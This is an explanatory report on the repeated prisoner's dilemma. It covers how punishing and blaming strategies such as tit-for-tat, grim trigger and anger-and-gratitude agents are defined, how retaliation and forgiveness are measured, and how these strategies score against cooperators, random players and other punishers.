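# Blame and punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: how agents that punish defection are built and what they do to cooperation

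## What is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and what do blame and punishment mean in it?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score lower when both defect than when both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and remember earlier ones, so a player can punish a partner for an earlier defection. Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use the repeated game to study when punishment increases cooperation and when it only leads to mutual retaliation.

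Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation interested in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the name and the prison story to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Cooperating means staying silent, because it refers to cooperating with the other suspect, not the prosecutor.

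### A single round

The game has four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. A common choice, used throughout this report, is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Player's move | Partner's move | Player's score | Partner's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
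| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about this score will therefore defect without needing to guess the partner's move. If the partner reasons the same way, each earns 1, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

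The ordering T > R > P > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. Akin's *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) explains that under this condition, two cooperators each get more than they would by equally splitting the total payoff from a round in which only one player defects. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, each player averages 2.5 a round by taking turns and 3 by always cooperating. If the temptation payoff T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and it would no longer be obvious that a partner should object to a player who defects every other round.

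Akin also stresses that the payoffs stand for utility, a measure of everything the player cares about, not money or years in prison. A prisoner who goes free but cannot bear having sent a friend to jail for 20 years has different payoffs, and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. The same is true of someone who enjoys revenge. Experimenters pay their subjects in cash and cannot see these feelings directly, so a subject who seems to waste money by punishing may be getting something the payoff table leaves out.

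Textbooks call P the "punishment" payoff, but it is only the score each player receives when both defect. Two players who defect in every round, regardless of what the other does, receive P each time even though neither is punishing the other. We therefore call P the mutual-defection payoff.

### What repetition changes

Playing many rounds does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds, they can reason backwards from the end. Neither player can respond later to a defection in round ten, so both defect in that round. What happens in round nine then has no effect on round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies even if the players share only the knowledge of an upper limit on the number of rounds.

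People mostly do not play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games with no known end, except in the last few rounds. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, told their subjects that a game would last between 20 and 100 rounds and stopped it after 50. By the strict argument, the limit of 100 should have led subjects to defect from the first round. They cooperated in most rounds, and their behaviour did not change abruptly towards the end.

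Most current work avoids the issue by giving the game no fixed end. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, called the continuation probability, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or four rounds at δ = 0.75 and ten at δ = 0.9. The chance of reaching a round k steps ahead is δ^k, so a point in that round is worth δ^k points now. Economists often use a discount factor instead, which shrinks later payoffs because the player is impatient, but the algebra is the same. At δ = 0.9, each player's expected total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points under permanent mutual cooperation and 10 under permanent mutual defection.

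A defection against a cooperator still gains 2 points in the round where it happens (5 instead of 3), but in the repeated game the partner can respond. The original defector loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every later round where mutual defection replaces mutual cooperation, and a high δ means that many such rounds probably lie ahead. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but only if their partners treat defectors differently from cooperators. Against a partner who ignores the past, defecting in every round remains the best reply however long the game lasts, so two players who always defect are in equilibrium in the repeated game too.

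### Strategies and five basic players

A strategy is a rule that gives a next move for every possible history of the game. It has to cover histories that may never occur, which is why strategies multiply so fast. A complete plan for three rounds must name a move for 21 situations: the opening, the 4 possible results of round one, and the 16 possible results of the first two rounds. That makes 2 to the power 21, or about 2.1 million, different plans, before anyone brings in chance. Researchers cope by concentrating on a few simple rules, and five of them come up constantly:

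- An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round whatever the partner does.
- An unconditional defector defects in every round whatever the partner does.
- A random player cooperates or defects by chance, with equal probability unless stated otherwise.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

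The unconditional players and the random player ignore history, so they make good test partners because any change in behavior during the game must come from the other side. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), a study of language models, used all three as fixed opponents, with random players that defected 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. It used only the games against the random players to measure how often a model answers defection with defection. That seems the right choice, because the measurement needs both defections to answer and cooperative moves for comparison, and each unconditional player provides only one of these.

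Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to history, and both are punishing strategies. A punishing strategy is a rule for playing the repeated game that makes a partner worse off after defecting than it would have been after cooperating. Unconditional defection is not a punishing strategy, because it hurts a partner just as much after cooperation as after defection and so gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

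### Retaliation, costly punishment and blame

Everyday speech does not distinguish between the ways a player might respond to a defection. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) describes a sanction-based strategy in which a player can withhold benefits until the partner starts to cooperate, or can impose a loss on the partner, possibly at some loss to itself.

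Retaliation means punishing a player by defecting in a later round, with no extra move added to the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts a retaliation whenever a player defects in the round right after the opponent defected. This is easy to measure, but it records only the sequence of moves, so a player that always defects is counted as retaliating at every opportunity. A high retaliation rate is evidence of punishment only if the same player defects less often after the opponent cooperates.

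An agent that retaliates by defecting loses nothing in that round, because defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round. It can lose only in later rounds, if its partner responds with more defection but would have returned to cooperation had the agent cooperated instead.

Costly punishment is a separate move in which a player pays to reduce another player's payoff. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) added this move to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Subjects could cooperate (pay 1 unit so that the partner received 2 or, in another treatment, 3), defect (gain 1 unit while the partner lost 1) or punish (pay 1 unit so that the partner lost 4). If the partner defects, a subject who also defects leaves both with 0 for the round, while a subject who punishes ends with −2 and leaves the partner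 with −3. Compared with defecting, punishing therefore lowers the subject's payoff by 2 units and the partner's by 3.

In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, subjects first chose to cooperate, defect or sit the round out. If both took part, each then decided whether to pay to fine the other, so a subject could cooperate and fine the partner in the same round. In the design of Dreber and colleagues, a subject who punished could not also cooperate in that round. A fine that comes with cooperation is easier for the partner to read as an objection to one particular act, whereas a fine in place of cooperation may look like plain hostility. *When Punishment Pays* (2013), a theoretical analysis, also treats cooperating and punishing as separate decisions, so the two traits can evolve independently and a cooperator need not be a punisher.

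Researchers disagree about whether retaliation counts as punishment. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reserve the word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least temporarily. They accept that ordinary usage is wider, but argue that withholding help from a cheat, or cheating back, is relatively easy to explain in evolutionary terms, and that the real puzzle is why anyone would harm another at their own expense. That is a good reason for biologists to use the narrow sense. The wider sense is used here because this report is about how responses to defection affect cooperation, and tit-for-tat and paying to fine a defector are alternative responses. "Costly punishment" refers only to acts that leave the punisher worse off.

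An older definition, which Raihani and Bshary credit to Clutton-Brock and Parker, also requires that the target behave more cooperatively afterwards, to the punisher's benefit. The meaning used here leaves out this requirement, because if punishment had to work to count as punishment, we could not ask whether it works.

Whereas punishment is a move in the game, blame is a judgement that a partner was at fault for defecting. Arai and colleagues point out that an otherwise good cooperator may fail to reciprocate by mistake, or because of injury or a lack of resources. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to a defection in the same way whatever its cause.

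The closest thing to a formal definition of blame in game theory is in *On blame and reciprocity* (Çelen, Schotter and Blanco, 2017). A player imagines being in the other's position and considers the other's act blame-free if he or she would have done the same or worse. An earlier version, *On Blame-freeness and Reciprocity* (Blanco, Çelen and Schotter, 2010), gives the example of a "Ms. Very Nasty" who is offered $1 out of $100. She would have offered 50 cents herself, so she has no complaint. In the strong form of the theory, players never punish blame-free acts, but they may leave a blameworthy act unpunished if the blame is slight or punishing would reduce their own payoff too much.

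The 2010 paper tested this in a contest where effort was cheaper for one side than for the other. Each subject played both roles at once, against different opponents, and could then punish, so the experimenters could compare what an opponent did with what the subject had done in the same role. When an advantaged opponent had pressed the advantage less than the subject did in that role, the subject left the opponent unpunished 81% of the time. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since people who seldom punish anyone would produce it too. The regressions are more persuasive because, once Blanco and colleagues accounted for the opponent's actions, the final payoffs did not significantly help explain who was punished.

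The test has odd consequences in the prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional defector can never blame anybody for defecting. A player who believes in answering defection with defection cannot blame a partner for doing the same, and so would not punish a justified retaliation, whereas tit-for-tat would defect in return.

Psychologists use the word "blame" in other ways. In-Mind's *Blame. What is it good for?*, a short essay, defines blame as a social act rather than a private judgement, arguing that nasty thoughts don't change anyone's behaviour until someone expresses them. In a bare prisoner's dilemma, players can express themselves only through their moves, so this definition would make blame hard to tell apart from punishment, though it may well be right about people who can argue, apologise and make excuses. The essay's list of what people consider when they assign blame does carry over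 to the game: whether the person caused the harm, meant it, had reasons for it and could have prevented it.

"Blame agent" has no agreed definition in any of these fields. This report uses "blaming strategy" to mean a punishing strategy that first judges whether a defection was the partner's fault, and punishes only if it was. The punishment may be retaliation or a paid fine. The standard of fault may be the put-yourself-in-their-place test or something cruder, such as checking who defected first. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are not blaming strategies, because they punish defection without judging fault.

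### Two ways to score a punisher

Whether punishment works depends on whether it is judged by the punisher's own score or by both players' combined score. The punisher's own score is compared with what the same player would have earned against the same partner under a different rule.

A player's own score and the pair's joint score both improve when punishment reforms the partner. A pair that moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's score from 1 to 3 a round and the joint score from 2 to 6. The two measures conflict when the partner does not change. If a player who has been cooperating with an unconditional defector starts to retaliate, the player's own score rises from 0 to 1 a round, but the joint score falls from 5 to 2 because the partner loses 4 points.

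Both measures differ from the amount of cooperation, which many experiments report first. The difference can be large with costly punishment. When a player gives up 1 unit to fine another player 4, the joint score immediately falls by 5, so players can cooperate more often than before and still end up with lower scores.

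## How is a punishing agent written as a rule?

The instruction "punish defection" is too vague to program or analyse, so the designer must decide what triggers punishment, how many defections that takes, how long the punishment lasts, what ends it, and whether to leave any of this to chance.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, defined 20 rules to estimate which ones their experimental subjects used. Several of the rules in the table below come from their list.

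| Rule | Whose defections count | How many it takes | How long punishment lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Partner's | 1 | Rest of the game | Nothing |
| Tit-for-tat | Partner's | 1 | 1 round, renewed by each new defection | Partner cooperates |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Partner's | 2 in a row | 1 round, renewed by each new defection | Partner cooperates |
| Two-strikes grim | Partner's | 2 at any time | Rest of the game | Nothing |
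| Fixed-length punishment | Either player's | 1 | 2 rounds | Two rounds have passed |

None of these five rules involves chance. Generous tit-for-tat does, because it sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a fixed probability.

Small changes in a rule's wording can produce quite different players. The two-strikes grim player in the table counts defections over the whole game. Fudenberg and colleagues have a similar rule that punishes only after two consecutive rounds that each include a defection. A partner who defects every other round triggers the first rule with its second defection, but can exploit the second rule forever.

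How the punishment ends matters just as much. The fixed-length punisher returns to cooperation after two rounds whatever the partner did in the meantime, so against an unconditional defector it cooperates in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on. Two-tits-for-one-tat also punishes for two rounds but restarts the count whenever the partner defects, so against the same opponent it cooperates only in round 1.

Fudenberg and colleagues call a rule lenient if it does not retaliate for a first defection, and forgiving if it tries to return to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, two-strikes grim is lenient but not forgiving, and tit-for-two-tats is both.

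### Reactive and memory-one notation

Theorists often write simple rules as lists of probabilities. A reactive strategy needs only two: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p reciprocity, q forgiveness, and the difference r = p − q the degree of reciprocity.

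Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), so its r is 1, the highest possible value. The unconditional cooperator (1, 1), the unconditional defector (0, 0) and the random player (½, ½) all have an r of 0, because the partner's last move doesn't change their probability of cooperating. A reactive strategy is a punishing strategy when its r is above 0.

If the partner cooperates in a share x of all rounds, the reactive player cooperates in a share q + rx in the long run. A player with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 cooperates in 30% of rounds against an unconditional defector, 60% against a random player and 90% against an unconditional cooperator.

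The pair (p, q) leaves out the opening move, which can change the outcome. Tit-for-tat and a player who defects first and then copies the partner are both (1, 0). Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, but if one of them opens with a defection instead, they take turns defecting forever. Wolfe and Plotkin avoid this problem by keeping both probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, so the effect of the first round fades.

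A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last move. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the last round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses this notation for most of the rules below.

| Rule | Reactive (p, q) | Memory-one, after CC, CD, DC, DD |
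|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, q) | (1, q, 1, q) |
| Unconditional defector | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Grim trigger | Not possible | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Not possible | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Any reactive strategy can be written in the four-number form by repeating p and q, but grim trigger cannot be written in the two-number form. After the partner cooperates, a grim player should cooperate if the partner has never defected and defect if the partner defected earlier, so p would have to be both 1 and 0. The four-number form avoids this conflict by also using the player's own last move. A grim player who defected last time was already punishing and must continue, while one who cooperated had not yet begun. The player therefore doesn't need to remember the whole game, because its own last move shows whether punishment had started.

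This works only if nobody makes mistakes. A memory-one grim player who defects by accident will treat that move as a sign that the punishment has started, and will keep defecting against a partner who did nothing wrong. A player who accidentally cooperates while punishing, in a round when the partner also cooperates, sees CC and goes back to cooperating.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. It differs from grim trigger only in the fourth number, which sets the response to mutual defection. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that both rules answer a lone defection with defection, but win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

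A rule that looks back n rounds needs 4^n probabilities, so longer memories quickly become unwieldy. Tit-for-two-tats looks back two rounds and needs 16 probabilities, while tit-for-three-tats needs 64. A memory-one player cannot tell a first defection from a second, so it can let a first one pass only by chance.

Two-strikes grim cannot be written as a rule that looks only at a fixed number of recent rounds. If the partner defected once, long ago, and has just defected again, the recent rounds look the same as they would after a first defection, so the player has to keep a count of the partner's defections.

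### Agents with anger and gratitude counters

Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2012), in *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, built agents that keep such counts. They gave the agents anger and gratitude, two of the 22 emotions in a psychological model. In their simulation, two agents stand on a grid that contains a tile and a gap. Each agent can see only one of these and asks the other agent where to find the one it can't see. Telling the truth counts as cooperating, and lying as defecting.

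The agent starts with a fixed first move and with both counters at 0. After each round, a mediator program tells it whether the partner cooperated. The agent then updates its counters and picks its next move, without looking at the payoffs. If A is the anger threshold and G the gratitude threshold, the rule for an agent that starts by cooperating is:

```
move = C, anger = 0, gratitude = 0
repeat each round:
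    play move, then observe the partner's move
    if move is C and partner played D:
        anger = anger + 1
        if anger = A: move = D, anger = 0
    else if move is D and partner played C:
        gratitude = gratitude + 1
        if gratitude = G: move = C, gratitude = 0
```

Each threshold can be 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine "characters". Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues numbered them, and Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues named them in *Mobility effects on the evolution of co-operation in emotional robotic agents* (2016).

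| | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1, Responsive | 2, Active | 3, Distrustful |
| A = 2 | 4, Accepting | 5, Impartial | 6, Non-Accepting |
| A = 3 | 7, Trustful | 8, Passive | 9, Stubborn |

With both thresholds at 1, the agent plays exactly tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. If it is cooperating and the partner defects, its anger reaches 1 and it defects next. If it is defecting and the partner cooperates, its gratitude reaches 1 and it cooperates next. If both players made the same move, neither counter changes and the agent repeats that move.

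Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues also showed this in ten games against opponents that act partly at random, where the two agents got identical scores. The result follows from the rule itself, so the games only check that the program follows the rule.

Agents with higher thresholds differ from the lenient rules in the first table. The follow-up paper *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour* (2012) specifies that the defections they count need not be consecutive. If a Trustful agent's partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, the partner defects in rounds 2, 4 and 6, and the agent defects in round 7. The partner cooperates in round 7, and the agent is cooperating again by round 8. A tit-for-three-tats player would never retaliate against this partner, because the partner never defects three times in a row.

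In the pseudocode, the anger counter rises only while the agent is cooperating and the gratitude counter only while it is defecting, but Collenette and colleagues describe anger as rising after every defection and gratitude after every cooperative move, whatever the agent is doing. The difference does not affect the Responsive agent, but under the second description a Stubborn agent might start a punishment with some gratitude left over and end it early. Against an opponent that defects every third round, a Stubborn agent and its opponent together score 1,036 over 200 rounds under the pseudocode and 1,089 under the other description. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report 1,036, so the pseudocode probably matches their program.

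The same structure covers two of the rules from the first table. If no amount of gratitude can end the punishment, an agent with an anger threshold of 1 plays grim trigger and one with a threshold of 2 plays two-strikes grim. The structure does not cover fixed-length punishment, because that ends whether or not the partner cooperates.

These agents are punishing strategies with an adjustable amount of patience. They don't assign blame, because they never judge whether an action was blameworthy. Every defection adds 1 to anger, whether the partner was greedy, mistaken or retaliating for something the agent did first. The rule therefore leaves out part of the definition of anger quoted in a longer version of *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, which is "disapproving of someone else's blameworthy action" and being displeased about the result.

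### Punishing partners in Melting Pot

Researchers also use punishing rules as test opponents for agents that learn. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of games, developed mainly at the AI company DeepMind, for testing how trained agents perform with partners they have never met. One of the games is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

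Players choose their moves by walking around a map and collecting items, green for cooperation and red for defection, until one player fires a beam at the other. The game then scores both players as if each had mixed the two moves in proportion to the items they hold. Each player starts with one item of each colour, so nobody can cooperate or defect completely. If one player has added five green items and the other five red, the first scores about 0.6 and the second about 4.2, instead of the 0 and 5 they would get for full cooperation against full defection. Trained agents usually have more than 50 such encounters in a game.

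Agapiou and colleagues define several punishing partners and say how an agent should treat each of them.

| Partner | How it plays | Recommended reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hair-trigger grim | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then always defects | Cooperate |
| Two-strikes grim | Cooperates until the agent defects twice, then always defects | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Copies the agent's last choice | Cooperate, and forgive if the two fall into alternating defections |
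| Noisy tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat with occasional extra defections | The same, with more forgiveness |
| Reforms if punished | Defects until the agent punishes it by defecting, then plays tit-for-tat | Defect at first, then cooperate once the partner does so consistently |

The advice on two-strikes grim is not strictly the best reply to that partner, because an agent that knew the rule could defect once without being punished. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the agent does not know the rule, and that testing for it by defecting would ruin the agent's relationship with a partner that punishes the first defection.

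If an agent tests its partner by defecting in round 1 of an ordinary 50-round game, it ends with 152 points against two-strikes grim, instead of the 150 it would get by cooperating throughout. Against hair-trigger grim, it gets 5 points and then at most 1 in each of the remaining 49 rounds, for a total of at most 54. The test risks losing 96 points to gain 2, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of facing the hair-trigger partner is below about 2%.

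The partner that reforms is the only one in the table that an agent has to punish to do well. It would defect for the whole game against an unconditional cooperator. Retaliating is also safe, because if the partner is an unconditional defector, defecting was the right reply anyway.

Returning to cooperation is harder than the recommendation implies. Even if punishment has led a partner to play strict tit-for-tat, that partner will not cooperate consistently with an agent that is still defecting. If both sides copy each other's last move, they can stay in mutual defection for good. The agent has to risk cooperating first, which plain tit-for-tat never does after its partner defects.

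*Melting Pot 2.0* also has an eight-player version of the game, in which grim partners switch to defecting against everyone for the rest of the game once any player has defected against them, so innocent players suffer too. The emotional agents in *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour* respond to each opponent separately, and can cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against another.

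### Measuring retaliation and forgiveness from play

When people or language models play, researchers can see the moves but not the rule behind them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, by Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, counts both retaliations and forgiven defections. A player forgives a defection by cooperating in the next round, and the paper's forgivingness score is the share of the opponent's defections that the player forgave.

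In the reactive notation, forgivingness estimates q, and the share of defections that the player retaliated against estimates 1 − q. Neither measure depends on p, so tit-for-tat and the unconditional defector get the same scores in the paper, 100 for retaliation and 0 for forgivingness. Estimating p as well gives r, which differs between the two strategies.

The paper's definitions are usable, but we would not rely on its published scores, because some of them do not fit the definitions. A random player should forgive about half of all defections and retaliate against the other half, but it scores 43.3 for forgiveness and 37.6 for retaliation. The unconditional cooperator scores 0 for forgiveness, although it forgives every defection it meets. Perhaps it met none, in which case the score should be blank. The version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection scores 100 for forgiveness and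 0 for retaliation, but a player that copies its opponent should score the reverse.

"Forgiveness" also means different things in different papers. Singh and colleagues use it for a player who does not retaliate at all, which is close to what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues measure leniency by how often subjects cooperate right after their partner's first defection. They measure forgiveness by how often subjects who began by cooperating, but defected after their partner did, return to cooperating. Tit-for-tat has no forgiveness in the first sense, but it has some in the second if its partner cooperates again.

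Another approach is to compare a player's moves with those of complete rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of language models, calculates how closely a model's moves resemble those that each of several known strategies would have played against the same opponent. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that each subject follows one of their 20 rules but sometimes departs from it by mistake, and they estimate the mix of rules that makes the observed moves most likely.

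For example, suppose a subject cooperates in round 1 and the partner defects. In round 2 the subject defects and the partner cooperates, and in round 3 the subject defects again. Grim trigger predicts all three of the subject's moves, whereas tit-for-tat predicts only the first two. If subjects make mistakes 10% of the time, the three moves have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under grim trigger and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under tit-for-tat, so they are nine times as likely under grim trigger.

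Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew, and it recovered roughly the right mix of rules. However, a subject whose real rule is not on the list will be assigned to the closest rule that is. The method also needs defections, because grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves when both players cooperate in every round. In most of their games, Fudenberg and colleagues had the computer reverse some of the subjects' moves at random, which produced defections even between players who both meant to cooperate.

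## What happens when a punisher meets a cooperator, a random player or another punisher?

These rules are simple enough that a few lines of arithmetic give their average scores against a known partner, and two sets of computer games provide a check. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program called RANDOM. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score from every pairing. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues also used games of 200 rounds, and tested each of their anger-and-gratitude agents against six opponents. Both sets of scores are averages over five games.

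Two players who always cooperate score 600 each over 200 rounds, and two who always defect score 200 each.

### Partners who never change

Against an unconditional cooperator, a punisher that opens with cooperation never has anything to punish. Both players score 600, although the punisher could have scored 1,000 by defecting in every round, which would have left its partner with 0.

An unconditional defector keeps defecting even when it is punished. Tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5, after which both players earn 1 point a round, so it loses the game 199 to 204. The Trustful agent, which retaliates only after the third defection, loses the first three rounds 0 to 5 and the game 197 to 212. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report exactly these scores.

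### A random player

A random player cooperates or defects with equal probability, whatever the punisher does. After the first round, tit-for-tat copies the random player's previous move, so it also cooperates half the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and tit-for-tat averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, or 450 over 200 rounds. Because tit-for-tat always cooperates in the first round, its exact average is slightly lower, at 449.25, against 451.75 for the random player. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report 449 to 451. In Axelrod's tournament, the score was 441 to 442.

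Rapoport and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, but it cannot fall far behind either. It answers every defection with one of its own in the next round, except a defection in the last round, so each game ends either level or with tit-for-tat exactly 5 points behind. An average gap of 1 point over five games means that RANDOM probably defected in the last round of just one of them.

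Grim trigger does much better. On average, the random player cooperates once before its first defection. Grim trigger earns 3 points in the cooperative round and 0 in the round of the defection. It then defects for the remaining 198 rounds, earning 5 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3. Its total is 3 + 0 + 594 = 597 points, and the random player's is 3 + 5 + 99 = 107. In the tournament, grim trigger, under the name FRIEDMAN, beat RANDOM by 598 to 108.

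Tit-for-tat won that tournament overall, though not the far larger one in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). But it scored the lowest against RANDOM of the eight entries that Axelrod classed as nice, meaning that they were never the first to defect. Whenever the random player cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, and half the time the random player defects in that round.

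The same reasoning covers any rule that cannot foresee the coin toss. If the punisher cooperates in a share c of all rounds, it averages 1.5 points when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so:

- the punisher averages 3 − 1.5c points a round
- the random player averages 0.5 + 3.5c
- together they average 3.5 + 2c

The random player defects every second round on average, so an agent with anger threshold A and gratitude threshold G needs about 2A rounds to become angry enough to defect. It then needs about 2G rounds to become grateful enough to cooperate again. In the long run, it therefore cooperates in a share c = A/(A + G) of all rounds.

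The table compares these long-run predictions with the results of Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues and, for the last two agents, with those in Lloyd-Kelly's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Modelling Emotions and Simulating their Effects on Social Interactions in Agent Systems*, which grew out of the same work.

| Agent | A, G | Share of rounds cooperating | Agent's score: predicted | Reported | Joint score: predicted | Reported |
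|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive (tit-for-tat) | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 450 | 449 | 900 | 900 |
| Accepting | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 400 | 398.2 | 967 | 973 |
| Trustful | 3, 1 | 3/4 | 375 | 372.4 | 1,000 | 1,003 |
| Passive | 3, 2 | 3/5 | 420 | 417 | 940 | 942 |
| Stubborn | 3, 3 | 1/2 | 450 | 446 | 900 | 902 |

The fit is close, and the agents' own scores fall slightly short mostly because they start in a cooperative mood. Only the ratio of the two thresholds matters, so a Stubborn agent does as well against a random player as tit-for-tat, although it changes its behaviour a third as often. Grim trigger is the extreme case, in which no amount of gratitude restores cooperation, so its share of cooperation falls towards 0 and its average score rises towards 3.

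Raising the anger threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the agent's score by about 77 points and raises the random player's by about 180, to 630. The joint score therefore rises by about 103.

Punishment deters nothing in these games, because the random player defects in half of all rounds whether its partner is tit-for-tat, grim trigger or an unconditional cooperator. Retaliation only protects the punisher's own score, and punishers that retaliate more thoroughly score higher. An unconditional defector averages 600 points against a random player, 3 more than grim trigger, because it never cooperates.

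### The price of tolerance

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues say that a tolerant agent must lose two points for every point that the pair gains. Their tables do not support this for the random player, against whom the agent loses 76.6 points while the pair gains 102.8, or about 0.75 points lost for each point gained.

The figure of two follows from the payoffs in the thesis. If the partner cooperates, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting earns 3 points instead of 5, and the joint score rises from 5 to 6, so the agent loses 2 points for a joint gain of 1. If the partner defects, the agent loses only 1 point by cooperating, and the joint score rises by 3, from 2 to 5. A random player cooperates half the time, so the agent loses 1.5 points on average for a joint gain of 2, or 0.75 points per point of joint gain, as in the tables.

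The two-for-one ratio does hold against another of their opponents, called Tester. In their version, Tester defects in round 1. If the other player cooperated in that round, Tester then repeats a cycle of two cooperations and a defection for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat retaliates one round after each defection, when Tester is already cooperating again.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's score | Trustful agent's score | Change in joint score | Points lost per joint point gained |
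|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 199 | 197 | +6 | 0.33 |
| Random player | 449 | 372.4 | +102.8 | 0.75 |
| Tester | 533 | 443 | +45 | 2 |

So tolerance has no single price, and it is cheapest against the partners who deserve it least.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues suggest that the sacrifice becomes unacceptable once the agent's own score falls below 200, since it could get that much by defecting throughout. That limit is too low for most of these pairings, because constant defection earns 200 against a partner who also defects throughout but about 600 against a random player. The Trustful agent's 372 is already a poor result compared with what it could have earned against the same partner.

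### Two punishers and one defection

Two punishers that both open with cooperation score 600 each, as two unconditional cooperators would. Differences between punishing rules appear only after somebody defects. In Axelrod's tournament, the eight nice entries, which included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, all scored between 594 and 602 against one another.

Suppose two identical punishers play 200 rounds, and one of them defects once, in round 1, but otherwise follows its rule.

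| Both players use | What follows the defection | Score of the player who defected | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustful agent | Cooperation in every later round | 602 | 597 |
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting for the rest of the game | 500 | 500 |
| Grim trigger | One round of retaliation, then mutual defection | 203 | 203 |

A single defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off an echo, a run of alternating or mutual retaliation. If one player defects in round 1, its partner defects in round 2 in response. The first player has gone back to cooperating by then, but it treats the retaliation as a new defection and answers it in round 3. The retaliation never stops because each player always responds to the other's previous move.

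An alternating echo lowers each player's average from 3 points a round to 2.5. Another stray defection during the echo can lead both players to defect in the same round and keep defecting, leaving each with only 1 point a round.

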